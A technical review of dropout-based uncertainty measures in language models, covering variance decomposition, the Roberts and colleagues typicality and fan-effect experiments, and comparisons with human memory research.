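| Animal | Probability of "bird" in five copies | Median | Variance | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 0.54, 0.57, 0.60, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.0018 | 0.042 | 0.07 |
| Penguin | 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.028 | 0.28 |

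The variance and standard deviation of the copies' outputs indicate more uncertainty about the robin, but the coefficient of variation indicates four times as much uncertainty about the penguin as about the robin, which is closer to how people respond.

Studies measure spread with different statistics, and a result for one may not hold for the others. In 2023, Roberts and colleagues used the coefficient of variation because the standard deviation rose and fell with the mean, which made copies appear to agree more whenever the probability was low. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues used the variance, and took the median of 50 copies as the population's prediction, following published advice on estimating a true value from noisy samples. Moore, Watson and colleagues used the standard deviation for each answer option.

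Roberts and colleagues gave two reasons for using a dropout rate of 0.1. Two earlier studies of similar models had found that this rate worked best for discouraging wrong, poorly supported outputs. Roberts and colleagues also tested rates from 0.1 to 0.8 and found no advantage in higher ones. Above 0.5, all the correlations with human behaviour disappeared.

The choice of 50 copies was a compromise between statistical significance and the amount of computation. With 50 copies, a standard test could distinguish the copies' probabilities from those of the unaltered model for six of nine models in one experiment and seven of nine in the other. This shows that dropout changed the outputs, but not that 50 copies are better than 20 or 200. If the copies' probabilities follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from 50 copies will typically be off by about 10%, compared with 13% for 30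 copies and 35% for five.

The researchers doubted whether dropout copies resemble a group of people, so they did not claim that their results would match those of a human study. They claimed only that testing many copies makes findings more robust, because a behaviour with weak support in the network is less likely to persist across the copies. The copies also have much more in common than people do, since they share all their training and most of their active units.

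### Splitting the total variance

The spread across copies leaves out the uncertainty within each copy, and a short derivation shows how much that is. Suppose that someone picks a copy at random and lets it answer a yes-or-no question, saying "yes" with its own probability $p$. Let $Y$ be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", let $E$ stand for an average, and let $m$ be the average of $p$ across the copies. $Y^2$ always equals $Y$, so the variance of the answer is

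$$\text{Var}(Y) = E[Y^2] - E[Y]^2 = m - m^2 = m(1-m)$$

A single copy's answer has a variance of $p(1-p)$ by the same reasoning. Averaged over the copies, this is $m - E[p^2]$. The variance of $p$ between copies is $E[p^2] - m^2$. Adding the two cancels $E[p^2]$ and gives back the total:

$$m(1-m) = E[p(1-p)] + \text{Var}(p)$$

Two populations with the same mean can divide the total very differently:

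| Probability of "yes" in three copies | Mean | Total variance | Average within copies | Variance between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | about 0.143 | about 0.107 |

Both populations answer "yes" half the time, so the answers alone are not enough to tell them apart. The spread between copies is zero in the first population, even though every copy is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no".

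*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) traces this split to a 2018 paper by Depeweg and colleagues, who applied it to models that predict numbers. In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) extended it to classification by treating each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question. They call the between-copy part, $\text{Var}(p)$, epistemic because it represents missing knowledge. If predictions are penalized by their squared error, the smallest achievable average penalty is $m(1-m)$, and learning the true value of $p$ would reduce it by $\text{Var}(p)$ on average.

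Sale and colleagues also showed that if every copy's probability shifts by the same amount, the variance-based measure of epistemic uncertainty stays the same, as it should, because the copies disagree no more than before. The entropy-based measure, mutual information, can change. For example, moving three copies from 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 leaves the variance unchanged but raises mutual information from 0.019 to 0.031 bits and the coefficient of variation from 0.16 to 0.41. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts the variance split for similar reasons. In practice the difference between variance and mutual information may be small. When Sale and colleagues used ensembles of five image classifiers to detect unfamiliar images, the two measures performed almost equally well on all four tests.

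The split also helps to explain why the standard deviation followed the mean in PopulationLM. The within-copy part can't be negative, so the variance between copies can't exceed $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the mean probability. With a mean of 0.5, the standard deviation can be as high as 0.5, but with a mean of 0.02 it can't exceed 0.14. When the target token is improbable, the standard deviation is therefore small even if the model is unstable in other respects.

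The formula separates variation within copies of a model from variation between them. The between-copy part represents epistemic uncertainty, or missing knowledge, only if the copies stand for different models that are plausible given the training data. The formula also works if the "copies" are reworded prompts, but the variation between them is then not necessarily epistemic. For example, if answers differ between clarifications of an ambiguous prompt, that variation counts as aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from the prompt's ambiguity.

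### Why repeated sampling adds so little

When someone samples repeatedly from one model with one prompt, $p$ never changes, so the between-copy part is zero. The answers still vary, but their variance is $p(1-p)$, which depends only on the token probability. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the variance is 0.21 however many answers the person collects. The share of "yes" answers among $n$ samples gets closer to $p$ as $n$ grows, with a typical error of

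$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 0.046 for 100 samples and 0.0046 for 10,000. The samples only estimate $p$ or, at another temperature, the probability adjusted for that temperature.

Repeated sampling is still useful when a service hides its probabilities, or when answers are so long that there are too many possible texts to list. For example, semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and taking the entropy of the groups. But the samples all come from one fixed model and prompt. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) argues for varying the prompt as well, because resampling a confidently wrong model tends to produce similar wrong answers, which makes the model look reliable.

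Combining the two methods can make the answers seem to depend on wording when they don't. Suppose someone tests several wordings of a question on a service that returns only text, and asks each version 20 times. Even if every wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, the share of "yes" answers will vary between wordings with a standard deviation of about 0.11 from chance alone. To find the effect of the wording, the person has to subtract the variance due to sampling or collect far more answers.

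### The methods in recent surveys

Surveys of uncertainty methods mostly evaluate a score by how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, which doesn't test whether it resembles human uncertainty. By that standard, dropout and ensembles are now mainly points of comparison for other methods. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* treats both as variance-based baselines, notes that researchers often use entropy instead, and cites machine translation methods that compare favourably with both and run much faster.

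Ou and colleagues list dropout and ensembles, but neither is among the 16 methods they tested on direct answers. The two that performed best, Deg and EigV, sample several answers and measure how far they agree in meaning. The probability of the whole answer, which takes only one run, ranked third. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only a model's text output and found that none was best in every setting.

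The usual objection to the older methods is that they require too much computation. Liu and colleagues call dropout and ensembles "computationally infeasible" for large language models because they require many runs or several models. They also cite an estimate of $12,000 per million queries for methods that take multiple samples from the largest models, with little gain in reliability. By contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) presents dropout as one of the more scalable options, because it compares dropout with older Bayesian methods that require even more computation.

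Ou and colleagues also put dropout in the class of methods that need the most computation, partly because they count the computation used to train a model with it. PopulationLM avoids that training by applying dropout masks to models that are already trained, which assumes that dropout works on them regardless of how they were trained. The remaining computation is modest for one-token answers. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues ran populations of 50 copies on an A100 graphics processor in Google Colab, using models as large as SOLAR, which has 10.7 billion weights.

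## The typicality test in masked and causal models

The first experiment to compare the spread across a dropout population with human uncertainty used typicality, not the fan effect. Roberts and colleagues released the paper in August 2023, and the AAAI version appeared in March 2024. The experiment tested whether outputs vary more across copies of a model for unusual members of a category, such as penguins, than for typical ones, such as robins. They varied more for unusual members in masked models and more for typical members in causal models.

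The experiment used models from 2018 and 2019, the largest with 355 million weights, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a test of language models. But the doubt about variance as a measure of human-like uncertainty began with this experiment.

### The 2021 forerunner

The experiment extended one by Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* They took the 565 items that Rosch's participants had rated, in ten categories such as birds, furniture and tools, and turned each into a sentence like "A robin is a bird". They then measured the probability each model assigned to the category name, given the words before it.

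The sentences in a category differed only in the item, and the model predicted the same word in each. If the test had measured the probability of the item instead, the result would also have depended on how common the word is and how it is tokenized. Rare words get low probabilities, and RoBERTa splits "ostrich" into "ostr" and "ich", then gives "ich" a probability close to 1 because it follows "ostr".

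The models' log probabilities had Spearman correlations of 0.24 to 0.41 with typicality. All the models gave typical items higher scores on average, but separated them from atypical items less sharply than people did. Larger models generally matched people's judgments more closely. A simple program that predicts words from sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did almost as well as several of the smaller neural networks, so much of the match may come from common word sequences.

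Misra and colleagues also ran a harder test. They gave each model a sentence with an invented property, such as "Robins can dax", and measured the probability it assigned to "All birds can dax". People generalise more readily from typical members of a category. The models did too, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.45. Causal models matched people slightly better than masked models of similar size on this test, so which design looks more human-like depends on the task. Both tests used a single unaltered copy of each model, so they measured probability but not spread.

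### Nine small models

Roberts and colleagues repeated the simpler test with 50 dropout copies of each of nine models.

| Model | Design | Weights (millions) | Training text listed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Masked | 66 | BookCorpus, Wikipedia |
| BERT Base | Masked | 110 | BookCorpus, Wikipedia |
| BERT Large | Masked | 340 | BookCorpus, Wikipedia |
| RoBERTa Base | Masked | 125 | BERT's data, Stories, Common Crawl, OpenWebText, news |
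| RoBERTa Large | Masked | 355 | Same as RoBERTa Base |
| GPT | Causal (labelled masked in the paper) | 120 | BookCorpus |
| DistilGPT-2 | Causal | 82 | BookCorpus, WebText |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 117 | BookCorpus, WebText |
| GPT-2 Medium | Causal | 345 | BookCorpus, WebText |

GPT is wrongly labelled as a masked model. It predicts from left to right, and Misra and colleagues list it among the causal models. If Roberts and colleagues kept the wrong label when they analysed the spread, their masked group included a causal model, and the reversal they found in "all causal language models" covers only GPT-2 and its two close relatives. Those three share their training text, so it is hard to tell whether the reversal comes from the causal design or from the GPT-2 family.

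### Probability rises with typicality

The probability of the category name rose with the item's typicality in nearly every category for every model. The exceptions were "tool" and "vegetable" for DistilBERT, and "tool" for DistilGPT-2 and RoBERTa Base. With all categories combined, the correlation was markedly higher in the masked models than in the causal ones. The categories with the strongest effects also differed between the two types of model.

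The effect was larger in categories whose members appear often in BERT's training text, with an average of more than 60,000 occurrences per item. In these categories, typicality explained between 10% and 25% of the variation in probability (correlations of about 0.32 to 0.50) for every model except GPT, which had much less training data. Even in these categories, typicality left at least three quarters of the variation unexplained.

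The correlations were lower in the dropout populations than in the unaltered models, and Roberts and colleagues concluded that single models tend to overstate human-like behaviour. However, part of the drop may come from random variation between the copies, which lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation is the same. They ran their tests without first averaging the copies' outputs, so this variation remained in the data. For example, if dropout noise made up a fifth of the variation in the outputs, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to about 0.36. The effect was still present under dropout, and the group summarised this part of the experiment that way a year later.

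Pooling the copies also makes the results look more precise than they are. With 565 items and 50 copies, each model yields 28,250 probabilities, but the copies are too alike to count as 50 independent subjects. The narrow confidence bands around the population's trend therefore give little indication of how the result would generalise to other models.

### The spread runs in opposite directions

Roberts and colleagues predicted that copies would agree less on less typical items. The standard deviation grew with the mean, so they measured spread by the coefficient of variation and correlated each item's value with Rosch's typicality ratings.

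| As items become less typical | Probability of the category name | Coefficient of variation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Masked models | Falls | Rises |
| Causal models | Falls | Falls |

The masked models matched the human pattern of greater hesitation over unusual items. Relative to their average, the probabilities from copies of the masked models varied more for unusual items, while those from copies of the causal models varied more for typical ones. Roberts and colleagues called the causal result surprising and listed it first among the questions for future work.

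Rosch's scale gives high numbers to poor examples, so a positive correlation between spread and rating means more disagreement about *less* typical items. In 2024, Roberts and colleagues wrote that the copies' standard deviations in the earlier study "tended to positively correlate with typicality" in masked models but not in causal ones. Taken literally, this would mean that masked copies disagreed most about robins, the reverse of the 2023 finding. The summary matches that finding only if "typicality" refers to the rating number. It also omits the division by the mean, and it could suggest that causal models showed no relation when they showed the opposite one.

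The human-like result in masked models probably depends on dividing the standard deviation by the mean. Typical items had higher mean probabilities, and the standard deviation grew with the mean, so the raw standard deviation was probably higher for typical items in these models too. The reversal in causal models is harder to attribute to the choice of statistic. The mean probability fell for unusual items, which on its own would raise the coefficient of variation. The coefficient fell instead, so the standard deviation must have shrunk proportionally more than the mean.

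The statistical evidence linking spread to typicality is weaker than the evidence linking probability to typicality. The chart of spread correlations uses a threshold of p < 0.08, which is more lenient than the customary 0.05 and the 0.03 used in the chart for probability. In a category of 56 items, a correlation of about 0.24 meets this threshold. Nine models and ten categories make 90 tests, so about seven would meet it by chance if spread were unrelated to typicality.

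Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. When Roberts and colleagues combined the well-represented categories, the correlations met a much stricter threshold of p < 0.01. But they acknowledged that the combined comparison is no longer controlled, because the category name changes as well as the item.

Another difference suggests that the spread means different things in the two designs. In masked models, the categories with the most human-like spread also tended to have the most human-like probabilities, but in causal models, the categories with the strongest reversal did not seem to be the ones where probability followed typicality best. Roberts and colleagues inferred that the spread of causal models represents something else altogether.

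### The "obvious sentences" explanation

Roberts and colleagues guessed that the reversal came from the training text. People seldom write anything as obvious as "A sparrow is a bird", so a causal model might have been trained on few such sentences and be unstable when it has to complete one. People have more reason to mention the category when the member is unusual. The researchers could not test this explanation because GPT-2's training text was not public.

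The premise has some support. Misra and colleagues cite earlier work showing that text gives a distorted picture of the world because it reflects what people choose to mention, and they suggest that future models may need to correct for how often atypical items appear in text. They also cite a study of parent-child conversations in which much of what the children heard about things was atypical.

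However, the premise doesn't explain why only the causal models reversed. BERT and RoBERTa also learn from text in which people leave out the obvious. RoBERTa's training data includes OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's WebText, so a difference in training text alone is unlikely to be the cause. Roberts and colleagues also mentioned the training objective. That is a more plausible cause, but they did not explain how it would make only causal models sensitive to missing sentences.

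The guess also fits poorly with the probability result. Causal models gave typical items higher probabilities, as masked models did. If they had rarely encountered "A sparrow is a bird", one would expect them to give "bird" a low probability after "A sparrow is a". The explanation works only if the rarity of such sentences makes the copies less consistent without lowering the average probability they give.

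The prompt might be responsible. After "A robin is a", a causal model can continue with "small", "common" or many other words before "bird". A masked model given a full stop after the gap has to finish the sentence with one word, which makes a category name much more likely. Dropout could then affect how a causal model continues the sentence as well as which category it chooses. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could do so by asking causal models a question that requires a one-word answer.

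The original guess is also easier to test now because some newer causal models, including OLMo 2, have public training data. Researchers could count how often sentences of this kind occur in that data and check whether the spread is larger where they are rare.

### Word frequency

Roberts and colleagues used word counts from BERT's training text to check whether word frequency could explain a correlation with typicality, since typical items might be more common words. They found that an item's frequency did not correlate with its typicality or with the normalised spread. BERT's probabilities had a correlation of −0.08 with frequency, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

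These checks make frequency an unlikely explanation for the BERT results. They are weaker evidence about GPT-2 because its training text was unavailable, so frequency may have contributed to the reversal.

Frequency did matter across categories. BERT's probabilities followed typicality more closely in categories whose members appeared more often in the training text, with a correlation of 0.70 across the ten categories and 0.98 without "tool" and "toy". Roberts and colleagues suspected that these two were exceptions because people prefer more specific names for their members, such as "hammer" rather than "tool". That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing which categories didn't fit, and the remaining eight categories are few for such a strong claim.

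When Roberts and colleagues raised the dropout rate, typicality effects lasted longest in the categories with the most training text. This suggests that a model needs plenty of text about a category before its probabilities resemble human typicality judgments. A comparison of spread in rarely mentioned categories may therefore test what a model failed to learn more than how it handles uncertainty.

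### Later typicality studies

Later studies used newer models and more categories, but most tested whether a model could identify typical items. In *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) represented each item as a list of numbers taken from a language model and calculated how close it was to the average for its category. Across 27 categories, the best model had a mean correlation of 0.429 with human typicality, and GloVe, a much older and simpler model, reached 0.421. The reported standard deviations show how much these correlations varied between categories, not how much copies of a model disagreed.

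Asking a chatbot directly for typicality ratings gives a closer match to human ratings. In *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, Heyman and Heyman (2023) had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rate items on the same scales as human participants. Its ratings had average correlations of 0.58 with Dutch ratings and 0.60 to 0.64 with English ones. In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) found average correlations for GPT-4o-mini of 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French, but only 0.17 in Portuguese, where the human data came from children.

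Both studies collected repeated answers, but neither tested whether ratings vary more for unusual items than for typical ones in the same category. Gupta and colleagues ran each prompt ten times but used only the average. Heyman and Heyman repeated their sessions a few days later and found correlations of 0.86 and 0.84 between the two sets of ratings, similar to those for people tested a day apart. They compared stability only between categories, and those with less stable ratings tended to match human ratings less well. Birds were among the worst on both measures.

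In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) made the most direct comparison between larger models and human hesitation. They used response times and mouse movements from 108 people who had sorted 19 animals, six of them atypical, into one of two categories. For a whale, the choices were mammal and fish. They tested 18 causal models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters.

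A language model processes its input in layers, and researchers can convert the state after each layer into a provisional prediction. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each model's provisional predictions favoured the wrong category and how many layers the model needed to settle on the right one. Both measures were generally higher for the atypical animals. Causal models can therefore show a human-like difficulty with unusual items, even though the spread across GPT-2's copies did not show it.

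On average, larger models explained less of the variation in how people sorted the animals, whereas Misra and colleagues had found that larger models did better in the simpler of their two tests. The two studies used different human data and different model measures, and 19 animals is a small sample. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the spread would no longer be reversed in a larger causal model.

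None of these later studies measured the spread across dropout copies, so the evidence for the reversal still comes from GPT-2 and its relatives. In 2025, Moore, Watson and colleagues used dropout copies of larger causal models and cited typicality as an accepted sign of human uncertainty, but they tested the copies on survey questions.

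## The fan effect test of token probability and variance

The typicality experiment raised a doubt about variance in causal models, which Roberts and colleagues pursued in 2024 with a second memory effect, the fan effect. They were the first to look for it in language models. In two of their six models, the probability of the right answer was lower where people would be slower to respond, but only for items missing from a list. The variance across dropout copies showed no such relation, though the evidence for this is limited.

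### Checking whether a bird is on a list

The first experiment used the ten categories that Rosch's students had rated. In each run, Roberts and colleagues listed a random half of a category's items in a prompt. They told the model to answer "present" if an item was on the list and "absent" if it was not, then gave a worked example of each. The prompt ended with an unfinished sentence about a test item, such as a robin, and they recorded the probabilities of "present" and "absent" as the next word.

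They tested about 60 items per category, listed and unlisted, on dropout populations of 50 copies, and took the median of the copies' probabilities. They repeated everything ten times with new copies and new lists. Of the six models, RoBERTa is masked and the others (GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and SOLAR) are causal.

The prediction came from Silber and Fisher's idea that the fan effect is a special case of typicality. A robin shares its features with most of the birds on the list, so it should be harder to be sure that a robin is missing than that a penguin is. If models have a fan effect, the probability of the right word should be lower for typical items. The usual typicality effect would be the opposite, since typical items had tended to raise the probability of the predicted word in earlier experiments.

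For unlisted items, the probability of "absent" fell as typicality rose in Mistral and SOLAR, with correlations stronger than −0.3 in a range of categories. Llama 3 showed a slight trend in the same direction, and the other three models showed no correlations of at least 0.3 in size. For listed items, Mistral's probability of "present" rose with typicality, the opposite of a fan effect. SOLAR's correlations for listed items varied across categories without any pattern.

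### Anderson's facts in a prompt

The second experiment used only Mistral and SOLAR, the two models that had shown the effect. Roberts and colleagues rebuilt Anderson's set of 26 sentences and put the whole set in the prompt. They drew the occupations and places at random for every trial so that natural pairings, such as a priest in a church, would not distort the results. They then added two worked examples and an unfinished sentence about a particular person in a particular place, and again compared "present" with "absent".

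| Experiment | Model | Probability of "absent" for unlisted items | Probability of "present" for listed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category lists | Mistral | Falls with typicality | Rises with typicality |
| Category lists | SOLAR | Falls with typicality | No consistent pattern |
| Person-place facts | Mistral | Falls with person fan; weaker relation with place fan | No significant relation |
| Person-place facts | SOLAR | Falls with person fan, rises with place fan | No significant relation |

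In this experiment, "significant" means a p-value of 0.01 or less. All the correlations for unlisted pairs were significant, including SOLAR's correlation with place fan, which had the wrong sign. None of the correlations for listed pairs were significant.

The result for unlisted pairs is harder to interpret because Roberts and colleagues included people and places with a fan of 0, meaning that they appeared nowhere in the list. Anderson's new sentences always recombined words that people had studied. A model can reject a pair containing a zero-fan word because that word is missing, without checking which person goes with which place. Suppose the average probability of "absent" is 0.9 at a fan of 0 and 0.7 at fans of 1, 2 and 3. Those four averages have a correlation of −0.77 with fan, although fan makes no difference among listed words. If the reported correlations include the zero-fan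 words, part of the apparent fan effect may come from the difference between listed and unlisted words.

The effects are also small. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may be weak compared with the probabilities themselves, and that it is unclear whether models make more recall errors when the fan is high.

### The probability cut-offs

The correlations cover only part of the data. In the plot of Mistral's results for unlisted category members, a distinct group of items had a probability of "absent" above 0.35. Roberts and colleagues took these to be the items the model had correctly treated as missing. They called 0.35 the "noise floor" and excluded everything below it from the correlations. They chose a separate cut-off for each model, answer and experiment after seeing the results, although SOLAR's two cut-offs in the first experiment were the same.

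| Experiment | Mistral, "absent" | Mistral, "present" | SOLAR, "absent" | SOLAR, "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category lists | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Person-place facts | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

They filtered the data because Anderson had found the fan effect in correct responses. But a low cut-off does not reliably pick out correct answers. If SOLAR gave an unlisted bird a probability of 0.25 for "absent" and 0.60 for "present", the bird would stay in the analysis as a correct rejection. Only a cut-off of at least 0.5 guarantees that the right word was the more probable one, and just one of the eight cut-offs is that high. Keeping every item for which the right word was more probable than the wrong one would have been simpler and would not have required choosing a cut-off after the fact.

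Discarding low values can also create a correlation where there was none. Suppose three typical items have probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and three unusual ones have 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70. Both groups average 0.40. A cut-off of 0.35 removes the lowest value from each group, which raises the average to 0.45 for typical items and 0.55 for unusual ones. This difference looks like a fan effect, but it comes entirely from the wider variation among the unusual items.

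Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, and if the upper group in Mistral's data is as distinct as Roberts and colleagues describe, moving the cut-off a little would affect few items. SOLAR is more concerning because its cut-off for "absent" more than doubled between the experiments. Correlations for the unfiltered data, or for several cut-offs, would show how much the results depend on the cut-off.

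### The variance result

Roberts and colleagues also ran the correlations in the category-list experiment with the population variance (the variance of the 50 copies' probabilities) instead of the probability, and found none that were significant. They report this result in one sentence, without coefficients or a breakdown by model or category. They report no variance analysis for the person-place experiment, which recreated Anderson's, so the only published test of variance against a fan effect is the one that used typicality.

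The null result for variance is limited evidence, because four of the six models had shown no significant relation between probability and typicality either. If a model has no fan effect on this task, the lack of a correlation between its variance and typicality is uninformative. Only Mistral and SOLAR remain as useful tests, and they are hardly independent because SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral.

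If "significant" has the same threshold here as in the rest of the experiment, a correlation of 0.25 in every category would count as no correlation, even though such a regular pattern would be worth knowing about. Roberts and colleagues also do not say whether they applied the cut-offs before testing the variance. If they didn't, the probability and variance results describe different sets of items.

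The result also does not repeat the group's 2023 finding, which used the coefficient of variation and showed a reversed relation in causal models. Dividing by the mean could easily have changed the outcome, because the typical unlisted items in Mistral and SOLAR had lower probabilities of "absent". Suppose that the standard deviation across copies is 0.05 for every item, and the mean probability is 0.9 for a penguin and 0.6 for a robin. The variance is then the same for both birds, but the coefficient of variation is 0.056 for the penguin and 0.083 for the robin. The robin should cause more doubt in this task, so the coefficient would look human-like only because the robin's mean is lower.

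No people took part in this experiment either. The comparison with humans relies on Rosch's typicality ratings and a theory about how typicality should affect the search for a missing item. A weak correlation could mean that variance doesn't reflect human uncertainty, or that people's uncertainty on this task doesn't follow typicality as the theory predicts. The drop in probability in Mistral and SOLAR makes the theory more plausible for those two models, but it isn't evidence about people.

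In the two related models, the variance across dropout copies had no strong relation to typicality in a task where token probability had one. This justifies the paper's cautiously worded doubt about variance, but it does not show that variance fails in causal models generally.

### Comparison with Anderson's subjects

The claim that these models have a *human-like* fan effect also needs checking. Anderson's subjects responded more slowly to both studied and new sentences as the fan rose, but the models showed the effect only for new pairs.

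Mistral's probabilities depended more on the fan of the person than on the fan of the place. Roberts and colleagues saw this as another similarity to humans, comparing it with the unequal fan effects that Radvansky and Zacks had found. But those effects came from sentences about objects, and sentences about people in places produce a different pattern.

*The organization of information retrieved from situation models* (Radvansky, 1998) tested facts about objects and facts about people in very small locations, with 48 subjects for each. For objects, such as a pay phone in the city hall, response time rose significantly with the fan of the object but not with the fan of the location. For people in very small locations, such as a witness stand, response time rose with the fan of the location, and the fan of the person had no detectable effect. The facts given to Mistral were about people, but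 its results resemble the human results for objects.

The places in Mistral's prompts were mostly large, including a park, a bank and a mall. For people in large places, human experiments have tended to find no clear difference between the effects of the person's fan and the place's fan, so there is no reason in the human data to expect a larger effect for persons. Anderson's averages are the closest comparison, because the models' facts copy his design. The models showed a fan effect only for new pairs. When Anderson's subjects rejected new pairs, raising the fan of the person from 1 to 3 slowed them by 104 milliseconds, and raising the fan of the place slowed them by 172. SOLAR's probability of "absent" even rose with the fan of the place, which would correspond to people becoming faster.

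Word order might explain Mistral's larger person effect. The listed facts named the person first, but the test sentence named the place first and the person last, immediately before the word the model had to predict. A causal model may give more weight to the most recent cue. Reversing the order of the test sentence would separate the effect of position from the effect of being a person, but Roberts and colleagues did not report such a test.

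### Why only missing items show the effect

Roberts and colleagues were surprised that listed items showed no fan effect, and explained it afterwards by analogy with searching a deck of cards. Someone who finds the card is certain it is there, but someone who doesn't find it may have overlooked it, which is less likely if the card is unusual. On this account, typicality and fan affect uncertainty only when the item is missing.

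This explanation makes sense for a model with the whole list in its prompt, but it doesn't fit people well. Anderson's subjects showed the fan effect even for sentences they had studied and knew well, which ACT-R attributes to slow retrieval, not to doubt about having missed something. A language model has no obvious counterpart to slow but certain retrieval, since it does the same amount of computation for any one-word answer to prompts of equal length. Its token probabilities may therefore show only the part of the fan effect that comes from doubt.

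Roberts and colleagues knew of no human experiment in which people could be sure of finding a listed item, and they called for one. The closest match to the models' task would be an experiment that lets people keep the printed list in front of them.

A simpler explanation for Mistral's results with category lists is a general preference for answering "present" when an item is typical. This preference would lower the probability of "absent" for typical missing items and raise the probability of "present" for typical listed ones, and Mistral showed both effects. Its uncertainty would then rise with typicality for missing items and fall for listed ones, even if its ability to tell them apart didn't change.

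Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) provide the best evidence on this question in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*. They gave OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 lists of 32 person-place pairs and asked about each listed pair and an equal number of recombined ones. Accuracy fell from 99.1% when every word had a fan of 1 to 91.5% when every word had a fan of 2.

Cao and colleagues then ran a much larger test with made-up names for objects and locations and seven fan levels from 1 to 20. Each run put 980 pairs in the prompt and asked about all of them and about 980 new combinations of the same names. Five runs with fresh names gave 9,800 answers. For each pair, they calculated the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "old" (on the list) to the probability of "new". This score is zero when the two are equally likely. The interquartile range in the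 table is the width of the middle half of the scores.

| | Fan 1 | Fan 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of listed pairs scored "old" | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| Share of new pairs scored "old" | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Mean log-odds, listed pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean log-odds, new pairs | −4.7 | about 0 |
| Interquartile range of log-odds, listed pairs | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Interquartile range of log-odds, new pairs | 6.1 | 8.8 |

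If we count only the two answers, the probability of "old" for a new pair with average log-odds rises from about 1% at a fan of 1 to about 50% at a fan of 20. For an average listed pair, it stays above 99%. The asymmetry that Roberts and colleagues found in Mistral and SOLAR therefore also appears in a stronger model. This experiment discarded no low-probability answers and recombined only names from the list. Errors differ little between fans of 1 and 2 and start to rise at a fan of 3.

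Roberts and colleagues suggested that longer lists might prevent models from finding the listed items and so produce a fan effect in models too. A list of 980 pairs did not produce one in GPT-4.1. The model's evidence for listed pairs grew stronger as the fan rose.

Cao and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity. A new pair consists of names that the model has already seen, and the more facts contain those names, the more familiar the pair looks. Familiarity pushes the answer towards "old" whether or not the pair was on the list, which makes a correct answer more likely for listed pairs and less likely for new ones. In ACT-R, by contrast, a higher fan weakens the activation of the studied fact, which should reduce the evidence for listed pairs. Cao and colleagues have not yet fitted both accounts to the data and compared them, but the direction of the results for listed pairs favours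 familiarity.

Familiarity is close to the simple preference for "present" described above, and the values of d′ suggest that this preference plays a part. This statistic measures how well answers separate listed from new pairs, regardless of any general tendency to say "old". It was lower at a fan of 20 than at its peak, but it did not fall steadily as the fan rose. It therefore seems that some of the extra errors came from a growing tendency to answer "old", and that the ability to tell the pairs apart changed less.

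The models' asymmetry has a partial human parallel in error rates, though not in Anderson's response times. Cao and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross in which people wrongly accepted 9% of new sentences at a fan of 1 and 22% at a fan of 4, while their recognition of studied sentences did not consistently worsen. In a 1977 experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, false acceptances rose from 3% to 7% as the fan went from 1 to 2, but correct recognition also fell, from 98% to 90%.

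The familiarity account is weaker for the category lists, where no name is repeated and a missing robin can seem familiar only because it is similar to other birds. Psychologists test for this kind of familiarity with lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", that leave out an obvious one, "sleep". According to *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), people claim to recognise the missing word 70% of the time, whereas larger language models hardly ever do. Cao and colleagues found a modest effect in GPT-4.1, which accepted 11.4% of such words and 5.3% of other unstudied words. Versions of Mistral and Llama 3 rejected every one.

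These results don't contradict the drop in Mistral's probabilities, because a model can reject every missing word but reject some with slightly less confidence. The results suggest that similar meanings confuse these models only weakly compared with repeated words, and that researchers should not assume the category-list effect would be as large in newer models.

### Interference in other tasks

Other recent studies test the same kind of competition with different tasks, and most of them measure accuracy. *The Interference Gap* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compared 112 people with three systems that retrieve documents for a language model. People's accuracy fell from 91.2% at a fan of 1 to 71.8% at a fan of 4. Over the same range, the accuracy of Dense Passage Retrieval, a standard system, fell from 94.1% to 58.2%, and it reached 44.7% at a fan of 8.

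Guo and colleagues also fitted a slope for how quickly each system loses the ability to tell the right fact from its competitors as fan increases, and reported 0.41 for people. But their d′ values for people fall from 2.84 at a fan of 1 to 1.67 at a fan of 4, a slope of 0.84 per unit of the logarithm of fan. Because this doesn't match the reported slope, the accuracy figures are safer to compare. The researchers also recorded participants' response times and their confidence in each answer, which could show where people hesitate. So far they have used the confidence ratings to estimate d′ and left the response times for later work.

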